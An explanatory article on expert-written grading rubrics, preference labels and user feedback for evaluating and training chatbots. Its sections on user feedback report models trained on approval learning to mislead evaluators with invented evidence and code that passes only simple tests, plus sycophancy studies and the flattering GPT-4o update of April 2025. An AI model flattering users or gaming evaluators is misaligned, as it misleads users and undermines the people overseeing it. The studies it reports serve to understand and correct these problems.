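# Expert-written rubrics for grading open-ended AI answers

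## What an expert's rubric adds to a preference label

An expert-written rubric is a weighted list of criteria for grading an AI system's answers to a task that has no answer key. Its writer has training or experience in the task's field, as a doctor, lawyer or bank treasurer might. AI developers use these rubrics to test and train their models. They pay experts to write them because much of what people ask chatbots is open-ended. A letter of legal advice, for example, can be good in many ways, and no program can check it the way it would check a sum or test code.

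A preference label records that a person liked one answer better than another, or gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such labels are older and much cheaper than expert-written rubrics. Developers use them to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns from the labels to predict which answer people will pick. It then scores the chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that get a high score, called the reward.

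A preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why. A rubric breaks that one choice into many smaller judgements. Each criterion is a single statement that a grader marks as met or not met, and its weight is the number of points it adds. A negative criterion describes a fault and takes points away. The grader can be a person but is usually a model grader, a language model that reads the answer and marks each criterion in turn. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational testing and define a rubric as having criteria that are explicit, organised, separable and open to independent checking.

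### From quick comparisons to written criteria

Modern RLHF began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They had no special expertise and typically took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of such feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method was meant for tasks like this, where anyone can recognise the right behaviour but nobody has a good formula for rewarding it.

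Researchers at OpenAI soon applied it to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used labels from workers at the data company Scale AI. It warned that if the people who supplied the training labels also judge the finished model, a good result shows that the model has learned to match their choices, but not that those choices capture what matters.

The recipe behind ChatGPT followed three years later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. They chose them with a screening test that looked for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, not for a profession. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model learned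 from the pairs through a simple rule:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The rule uses only which answer won, not the contractor's reason for preferring it. It still worked very well. The contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but not that training. They also ticked eleven yes-or-no flags, such as whether an answer made something up or gave harmful advice. The flags look like an early rubric, except that the same eleven applied to every prompt, from a story about a frog to a summary of a contract.

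Translation researchers had already found that untrained judges could be unreliable. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated entries from a 2020 translation contest in which crowd workers had ranked a human Chinese-to-English translation last of the nine entries they scored. When professional translators marked every error in the same texts, with its type and severity, that translation rose to second of ten, behind only another human translation. The study also had both groups score the translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. Crowd workers placed the same human translation seventh and professionals placed it second, so most of the correction came from using professional judges. Marking the errors also showed what was wrong with the machine translations, which a single score doesn't show.

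The same difficulty arose with chatbots as their answers grew more technical. In *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza reports that the industry worried progress would stall, because models trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies have tried to create one by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work good. One of Dzieza's subjects, a former journalist and content marketer, joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, compared with seconds for Christiano's contractors. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics,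 biology and engineering* describes the same change at the data companies Scale AI, Toloka and Turing.

The best-known public product of this shift is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, and 262 physicians practising across 60 countries helped build it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to Chen and colleagues.

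### One treasury question, graded both ways

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), published later in 2025, is a comparable collection for finance and law, containing 1,100 questions with rubrics by professionals in the two fields. One question comes from bank treasury, the department that makes sure a bank can make its payments when they are due. The user asks how to keep the bank's liquidity coverage ratio above the regulatory minimum through a 150-basis-point sovereign spread shock and a 10% increase in repo overcollateralisation, without a forced sale of assets.

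The jargon hides a fairly simple problem. The ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the cash it would lose in a bad month:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 stressed days

In this scenario, the extra yield that investors want for holding government bonds jumps by 150 basis points, or 1.5 percentage points, and the bonds the bank already owns lose value. At the same time, lenders in repo, which is borrowing against securities, want more securities for the same cash. After a chatbot's first reply, the user sends the message that the rubric covers, asking the chatbot to work backward from the point where the ratio would fail, set early warning triggers, and give the exact steps that would hold the ratio steady through payment deadlines.

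Suppose two chatbots reply. Answer A is two well-organised pages advising the bank to monitor its liquidity closely, diversify its funding, arrange secured credit lines in advance and act early. Answer B is shorter and drier. It gives the formula, defines failure as a ratio below 100% within five days, and tells the treasury to act when the ratio comes within 10 points of the minimum, when top-tier assets drop below 75% of the liquid stock, or when use of intraday credit passes 78%. A preference label records only which answer the person preferred, so it would be the same whether they had checked the thresholds or merely liked the layout.

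The rubric has 17 criteria, all of them positive, with weights that add up to 124. Eleven of them appear here in shortened form.

| What the answer must contain | Weight |
|---|---|
| The formula for the liquidity ratio | +10 |
| One defined point of failure, used throughout | +10 |
| At least three numerical warning triggers | +10 |
| All four steps to take after a warning: payment timing and netting, same-day secured borrowing, collateral upgrade, portfolio rotation or asset sales | +10 |
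| A statement that the triggers come from working back from the point of failure | +9 |
| At least three live metrics to monitor | +8 |
| For each step, whether it raises liquid assets or lowers outflows | +7 |
| A role responsible for each step, such as the collateral team | +7 |
| At least two payment or settlement cut-off times | +6 |
| A backup in case secured credit lines shrink | +4 |
| Automatic extra charges on new trades that worsen the day's liquidity | +3 |

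Answer A misses the first three rows. Even if it met every other criterion it could reach only 94 points of 124, or 76%.

A treasurer would care whether an answer gives a specific trigger for action or only advises monitoring liquidity closely. Suppose a bank has 120 million euros of liquid assets and 100 million of stressed outflows, a ratio of 120%. A shock that removes 15 million of usable assets lowers the ratio to 105%, and losing a further 6 million lowers it to 99%, below the failure point of 100%. A trigger at 110% would alert the bank while it still had 10 million to spare. The general advice sets no threshold, so the timing of any response would depend on when someone became worried.

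### What the expert supplies

The most immediate benefit of a rubric is that it shows where an answer went wrong. A developer who learns only that Answer A lost has about two pages of text and no way to tell which part was at fault. The three unmet criteria show that the answer lacked a formula, a failure point and thresholds. Akyürek and colleagues criticize public arenas, where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, for producing results that are "coarse and difficult to interpret".

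The rubric also preserves some of the expert's reasons for the requirements. A warning trigger means little until the bank has defined the failure point it warns about, so the failure point carries as much weight as the triggers, and a separate criterion, at +9, links the two. Each criterion also has a category that indicates its purpose. The one about raising assets or lowering outflows falls under transparency and auditability because it lets another professional check the reasoning. The rubric still explains less than the treasurer could in person. For example, a grader who sees only "at least three" can't learn from it why two would not be enough.

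A rubric's weights indicate how serious each fault is. In PRBench, a weight of 8 to 10 marks a criterion an answer must meet to address the question, so an answer loses 10 points for omitting the triggers and 3 for omitting the surcharge on new trades. Judging severity requires knowing a fault's consequences. In translation, for example, Freitag and colleagues set a penalty of 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error but 5 for one that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma". Only a reader who understands the sentence can tell which penalty a missing comma deserves. Preference labels can also reveal severity, but only over many comparisons in which the fault happens to decide the result.

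An expert's rubric can also include requirements that the user did not know to state. The treasury user asked for triggers and steps. The rubric also requires a person responsible for each step, at least five key assumptions, and a fallback if lenders cut the bank's credit lines. The gap between user and expert is wider in law, where Akyürek and colleagues class the user as a non-expert in 47% of the questions. One legal task concerns a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer and now faces a felony wiretapping charge. Its rubric gives 9 points for arguing that the court should dismiss an indictment that does not allege a knowing state of mind. A user who has never heard of that defence cannot ask for it or mark down an answer that omits it.

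An expert's additions can also miss what the user wants. A treasurer who writes fluently about repo overcollateralisation presumably knows the formula for the liquidity ratio, and an answer that skipped it might serve that reader just as well. The rubric still weights the formula at +10, which makes leaving it out a critical omission. It also gives full marks for three arbitrary triggers and none for two well-chosen ones. One professional made these choices and a second reviewed them, and they deserve the same scrutiny as any professional's choices.

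Finally, an expert's rubric can be used to grade answers that have not been written yet. Akyürek and colleagues graded 20 models against the same rubrics. Comparing 20 answers to one question pair by pair takes 190 judgements, and a twenty-first model adds 20 more. With the treasury rubric, a model grader makes 17 judgements about the new answer, and the treasurer does no further work. A reward model trained on preference labels can also judge new answers. Those that Ouyang and colleagues trained correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were not in the training data. But a reward model's standard is spread across its parameters, so a treasurer cannot read it or remove a criterion that is wrong.

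### What a preference label does better

Preference labels take less expert time than rubric grading, even when the rubric has already been written. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers graded AI answers to 30 legal tasks, using existing expert-written rubrics for some tasks and pairwise preferences for others. The median time was 4.73 minutes to score one answer with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to choose between two answers.

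Preferences were quicker to collect than rubrics and also ranked the answers better. Yang and colleagues had instructed a model to write each answer at one of three levels of quality, so they knew how the lawyers should rank them. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The gap was much smaller for single judgements, which favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time under preferences and 54.2% under rubrics. Pooling judgements magnifies this difference. The study has about 17 preferences for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each is right 54% of the time.

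One explanation is that a preference records an overall impression, including qualities nobody has put into words. Experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force or strategic judgement in a memo but find it hard to list the parts in advance, much as Christiano's contractors could recognise a backflip. PRBench's rubrics are meant to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which may be impossible for work of this kind. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, notes that rubrics do not catch every fundamental error either. In the lawyers' scores, the better and the worse answer earned the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

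The preferences may have identified the better answers partly because those answers were usually longer, and people tend to favour length. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer in a pair was longer and asked lawyers to judge again, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the preferences' edge over chance. Some of that may be legitimate, since a careful legal answer covers more exceptions. The result also depends on the particular rubrics, which weren't designed to detect the depth and nuance that the experimenters varied. The experiment is strong evidence that an expert's rubric can rank answers badly, but weaker evidence that preferences rank them well for the right reasons.

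Those preferences came from lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, so the study compares two ways of recording expert judgement. It provides little evidence about the clicks of ordinary product users, on which OpenAI partly relied in 2025 for an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter people. Developers who only want to know which of two models writes the better brief may do well to hire lawyers and ask them to choose, but they need the criteria if they want to know what to fix.

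A grader can use a rubric while comparing answers. *SoK* calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers. It cites a study of US law exams in which a model grader that compared answers using the rubric matched one that scored each answer separately. Nobody has yet tested having a grader compare answers against fixed sample answers and give a reason for each criterion.

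## Why product users cannot reliably grade some answers

Developers of popular chatbots get free judgements from users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick the better of two answers, and come back the next day or stay away. The product is for these users, and for many tasks a developer has no good reason to pay an expert, such as a tax lawyer, to judge the answers instead. For other tasks, users lack the knowledge to see an error or the time to look for it, or they find out long after they have clicked. They also tend to like answers that agree with them. Few users click, and a click comes with no explanation.

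### Errors the reader cannot see

Medical advice is a clear example of the knowledge problem. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on the health site HealthTap. Four practising physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments with 300 members of the public, using 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 replies that doctors had written on the site.

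When participants didn't know who had written an answer, they found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. They also said they were likely to follow the bad advice. They correctly guessed whether a doctor or a model had written an answer about half the time, and they were as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. Style may explain some of this, since several of the doctors' replies look hurried and contain typing errors, and participants rated the AI answers as easier to understand.

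Programmers can still miss errors in an answer even when they can run its code. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. All 12 tried at least some of the code in their own tools, but they missed 39% of the wrong answers. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time, but when they chose ChatGPT's, it was wrong in 77% of cases. Seven participants blamed thorough, readable explanations for their mistakes, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The study found no significant link between missing an error and knowing the topic, though 12 people are too few to rule one out.

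Both studies tested models that are now outdated. Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of the answers from the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, but that figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of current models. Readers have changed less than the models, and the errors that remain in a better model's answers may well be harder to spot.

More recent work casts doubt on whether professionals reliably see what the public misses. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated answers by models and by licensed therapists, and both groups rated the models' answers higher. The ratings concerned qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect, and the models may have been better at those. The ratings don't show whether the advice would have helped anyone, and participants were unsure about that too.

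### Minutes to judge, hours to check

Readers who know enough to grade an answer also need time to check it. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) is a benchmark of tasks for investment bankers, consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors that would each take an expert one to eight hours. Checking such work is usually faster than doing it, but it still takes longer than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

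In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when hurried readers judge answers from a model trained to win approval. They gave a small model long passages, each with a question and two possible answers, and had it pick one answer and argue for it. They then trained it with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and choose between two anonymous answers. Thirty-five readers hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

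Training raised the share of the model's answers that readers accepted by 9.4 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The readers' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a second reward model, based on people's ratings of this kind of argument, the error rate rose more, from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

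Pooling many users' clicks cancels out individual mistakes only if each user is right more than half the time. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 41.5% of the time, as these readers were on average, the majority is right about 24% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

The programming half of the study shows how a model can learn to exploit a shortcut that evaluators take. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were partly wrong and harder to read. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models in these experiments were small, and the evaluators had no use for the answers. A programmer who needs working code can spend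 more than ten minutes checking it and will notice if it crashes.

Experts also skip checks that nobody asks them to make. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) observed ten specialists evaluating a system that answers scholarly questions. Only one deliberately checked the citations without being prompted; the others came across wrong ones by accident. A rubric is therefore useful even for expert graders, because a criterion requiring every citation to support its claim makes checking citations part of the job.

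When users can check answers quickly, their votes usually match experts' judgments. *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets visitors run the code from two models before choosing between them. Two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of those comparisons again, running the code themselves. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

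Agreement was lower in *Search Arena* (2025), where visitors compare answers that models wrote from web searches. Three expert annotators agreed with visitors 68% of the time on 100 samples, excluding ties, when random voting would give 50%. The two sites differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but checking a claim on Search Arena requires opening and reading the sources, which is more work than running a program.

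### Advice that fails later

Users can discover some errors only after acting on the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) shortened this delay to fit within a single session. Two hundred participants shopped through a chatbot, each with a requirement such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

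Half the participants used a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |

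In the last row, a purchase that fails the requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 euros when the cheapest suitable product was 800 euros scores 0.8. On average, shoppers using the first model would have done better to buy nothing. Yet its immediate rating was slightly higher, so a developer who looked only at that rating would have had no reason to choose the other model.

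A language model replaced the human raters during training, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real customers' feedback produces this result. It does show that a customer's satisfaction and the quality of the purchase can diverge within minutes. A tenant who signs a lease with a defective clause may not discover the defect for years, and someone whose chatbot missed a diagnosis may never connect the harm with the answer.

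### Answers that please

Users can also prefer a worse answer because it flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. On average, the 11 models tested told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

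Two experiments with 1,604 participants then measured the effect on users. In one, people read an imagined dispute and a chatbot's reply. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set some chatbots to side with the user and others not to. In the live discussions, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that used those ratings as a reward would train the chatbot to take the user's side.

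The same pattern appears in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, searched 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgement or leading the user to act against their own values. In some, the chatbot wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the moderate and severe cases had above-average thumbs-up rates.

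A high rating does not prove that the user was harmed. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, and they accept that some people may want to defer to an AI. But they also found users who sent a message the chatbot had written and regretted it, saying it "wasn't me". If those users had given the chatbot's answer a thumbs-up before sending the message, the rating would have recorded the answer as a success.

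Developers can also deliberately tune models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to the Arena leaderboard. The site said this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and changed its policies in response.

### Who clicks, and what a click means

The users who leave ratings are a small and unusual sample. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant by 372 developers at Google. The developers, who had little reason to interrupt their work, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. When a model judged the mood of the developers' next messages, it detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, mostly negative. This provides more feedback than ratings alone, but users may be frustrated by a correct answer they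 don't understand or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a commercial chatbot, explains why its team decided not to train directly on users' thumbs ratings. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. They often rewarded the final answer but not the useful clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained on the clicks favoured long answers over questions. Some clicks reflected how an earlier part of the conversation had gone.

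The mix of tasks also caused problems. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the romantic role-play they rate and 60% of the image requests. A reward model can predict many clicks correctly by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes an image or a story good. The team kept the click data as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

Users' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes on fixed versions of models and finds that people's standards have risen, so the same answer can be rated worse later. Arena voters can choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad", but none of these options records what was wrong. When approval falls, a developer has to work out whether the model got worse, users became more demanding, or different people started rating answers.

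### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these problems occurred together in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

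OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen:

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user reward

Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on the user reward, is 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. Raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher whenever w is above one third, even though the rewards for each answer stay the same.

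The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose between a handful of candidates. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before release, also generally looked good.

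In the remaining, less formal check, experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The update had good numbers but some testers disliked it, and OpenAI chose to launch it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the flattery by changing the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term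 feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

The rollback restored a version that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GPT-5 replaced that version in August and flattered users less, but some complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

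OpenAI's own offline evaluations also missed the problem, so the evidence does not fully support the conclusion that the users were wrong and the experts were right. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's written rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. A rubric is also an offline evaluation, and one without a criterion for flattery would probably have passed HH as well.

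The testers also weren't using a rubric. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the testers had only an impression to weigh against several favourable measurements. A negative criterion such as "praises a plan without mentioning its most serious weakness", scored at −8, would have given them a failure rate to report, provided someone had thought to write it.

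Users also helped to catch the problem. Clicks and return visits in the A/B test favoured HH, but within a weekend of the full launch people were complaining in public about what was wrong with it. Their written complaints, unlike the clicks, were specific enough to act on.

### What users know that experts do not

The best argument for user feedback is that users have information nobody else has. A tenant who wants help with a letter to her landlord knows whether she hopes to stay in the flat, how he reacted to the last letter and how much she can risk losing. A housing lawyer can write a rubric that covers notice periods and statutes, but has to guess at her circumstances and aims, and may reward a firm legal threat when she wanted to stay on good terms with him.

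Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how useful such information is by having models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. They used both real conversations and artificial ones where they knew the right result. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often. When a model had fixed a problem only because of the feedback, model graders often preferred the worse answer to the corrected one.

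This is a problem for rubrics, because model graders usually apply them. A grader might do better if a criterion named the problem, but the expert writing that criterion would need to know what the user knew. The result also helps explain why an earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), found feedback within conversations useful for understanding users but noisy for training. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, some of the apparent noise comes from graders that cannot recognise an improvement. Both studies concern what people write in a conversation, which can include a reason, so they are weaker support for training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

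Some users are experts. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, matched votes on Scale AI's comparison platform to the voters' professions, using job titles from their CVs. Profession affected which models people preferred, even after the researchers accounted for the topic of the prompt. In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, for example, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other voters did. But in many professional subjects, few of the prompts came from experts. Healthcare professionals wrote only 11% of health prompts, and people working in law and policy wrote under 4% of the prompts in those fields. When a developer pools all the votes on legal answers, lawyers' votes therefore have little effect on the result.

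### Finding the experts among the users

One remedy is to count experts' votes separately. In November 2025 LMArena, the organisation that runs the Arena website, launched Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,460 and 1,465 points in the general ranking, but 1,545 and 1,440 on expert prompts.

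A gap in Arena scores converts into a chance of winning by the same kind of rule as a gap in rewards, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. Leaving out ties, Opus would win about 49% of votes against Grok based on the general scores, but about 65% based on the expert scores. A developer choosing a model for professional work would see Opus's advantage only in the expert scores. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower with experts than with general users.

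LMArena (now Arena) attributes the difference to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but the expert ranking uses harder questions as well as different voters. Opus may be better at hard questions in a way that non-experts would notice too. Separating these explanations would require showing the same answers to experts and non-experts. A hard prompt is also imperfect evidence of the user's expertise, because a student can paste in an exam question they could not grade. The same caution applies to the site's rankings for prompts associated with particular occupations.

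Other projects check the voters more carefully. *SciArena* (2025) compares models' answers to questions about scientific literature and considers a general user base inadequate for the task. It collected 20,832 votes from researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had a panel of experts cast more than 6,000 votes on AI-generated research ideas, and the experts often disagreed. These voters are closer to hired evaluators than to product users, and their time is no longer free. The developer still gets a preference label, though from someone better placed to judge.

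### Deciding whether user feedback is enough

To decide whether user feedback is enough for a given task, a developer can ask whether a typical user, with the time and tools they have, would notice a serious error before relying on the answer. If so, user feedback is probably enough, as long as users aren't likely to rate an answer highly just because they like what it says. If not, there may be a simple fix, such as letting users run the code or asking them again after they have acted on the answer. Expert judgement is worth paying for when no such fix will work and a missed error would have serious consequences.

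| | Joke | Holiday plan | Tax restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user see a serious error? | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| How long does a proper check take? | Seconds | Up to an hour or two | Hours of a specialist's time |
| When does the result appear? | At once | During the trip | Perhaps years later, at an audit |
| Is a pleasing answer a problem? | No, pleasing is the aim | Sometimes | Yes, a bigger saving looks better |
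| What does a missed error cost? | A moment | A spoiled day or a missed flight | Back tax, interest and penalties |
| Is user feedback enough? | Yes | Yes, after the trip, with some facts checked separately | No |

A joke succeeds if the user finds it funny, so a comedian could not overrule a user who didn't laugh. The comedian could explain why the timing failed, which might help a developer improve the model's jokes.

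Users can easily check most of a holiday plan, but not all of it. *ProfBench* (2025) gives a similar everyday example, a request for somewhere to have dinner in New York on a Tuesday with a vegan friend. Anyone with a phone can check that the restaurant is in the city, is open that evening and can serve vegan food. Users also know better than any travel agent whether their children will tolerate two museums in a day. They may not think to check entry rules and minimum connection times until it is too late, but the developer can compare those with official sources. For the rest, the developer should ask for a rating after the trip, because users who have just read the plan can only say whether it sounds enjoyable.

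Users cannot reliably grade advice on tax restructuring. Suppose a chatbot tells the owner of a family company that moving its property into a new holding company will save 40,000 euros a year, but overlooks a condition of the tax relief involved. The owner gives the answer a thumbs-up. Three years later the tax authority audits the company and demands 120,000 euros, plus interest and penalties. By then the thumbs-up has been used in training, and users may have repeatedly chosen this answer over a more careful one that promised a smaller saving. Asking a thousand other owners would not help if they all preferred the larger figure.

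A user who is a tax adviser could recognise the missing condition, but only by working through the proposal, which an adviser using a chatbot to save time may not do. The developer needs someone whose job is to check the proposal. That person still needs some facts from the owner, such as whether she plans to sell the company or leave it to her children, because the best structure for one plan may be wrong for the other.

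## Choosing the experts and budgeting their hours

A developer that needs a rubric for tax advice can start by checking that the writer is a tax adviser. But the adviser may still be unable to write a rubric, because advising clients and writing criteria for someone else's advice are different skills. Many open-ended tasks, such as planning a career change, also don't belong to any profession, so there is no professional qualification to check.

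### Who counts as an expert

PRBench, the finance and law collection that contains the treasury question, chose contributors mainly by their credentials. Akyürek and colleagues required every legal contributor to hold a JD, the American graduate law degree, or its equivalent elsewhere. For finance they accepted a Master's degree, a CFA (a professional qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. The 182 contributors also passed a résumé check and an internal test, and each worked only on topics within their expertise.

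Credentials are quick to check, and they rule out people with no training in the field. The restriction on topics probably improves the rubrics as much, since a law degree doesn't make a divorce lawyer an expert on patents. The finance requirement is loose enough that a new graduate with a Master's degree and no job could meet it, but the treasury rubric gives points for payment cut-off times and for naming who is responsible for each step, which people tend to learn at work rather than at university.

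ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 tasks in seven professional fields, required at least three years' practical experience, then tested candidates with an exam in their own field and then a trial task. The trial, the only one of these checks that directly tests the skill the developer is paying for, used the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior specialist reviewed each trial and could return or reject it.

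Screening experts through trials also takes a lot of time. To keep the collection varied, ByteDance Seed allowed each expert to submit at most three prompts. More than 1,000 experts took part, so the team had to review at least three successful trials for every four tasks it kept, plus the trials of everyone who failed. PRBench averaged six tasks per contributor, which requires less screening per task and gives people more practice, but makes the collection depend more on each person.

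The XpertBench contributors held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences, so at most about a third of the pool had either credential. Many of the others worked in fields such as computer science and the humanities, where a recruiter usually has no licence to check and has to rely more on the exam and the trial.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the word "expert" more loosely. It contains 101 questions, with rubrics, for AI agents that search the web and write reports. Its experts had strong STEM backgrounds and were skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. They worked only in domains they knew, but they weren't specialists in the subject of each prompt.

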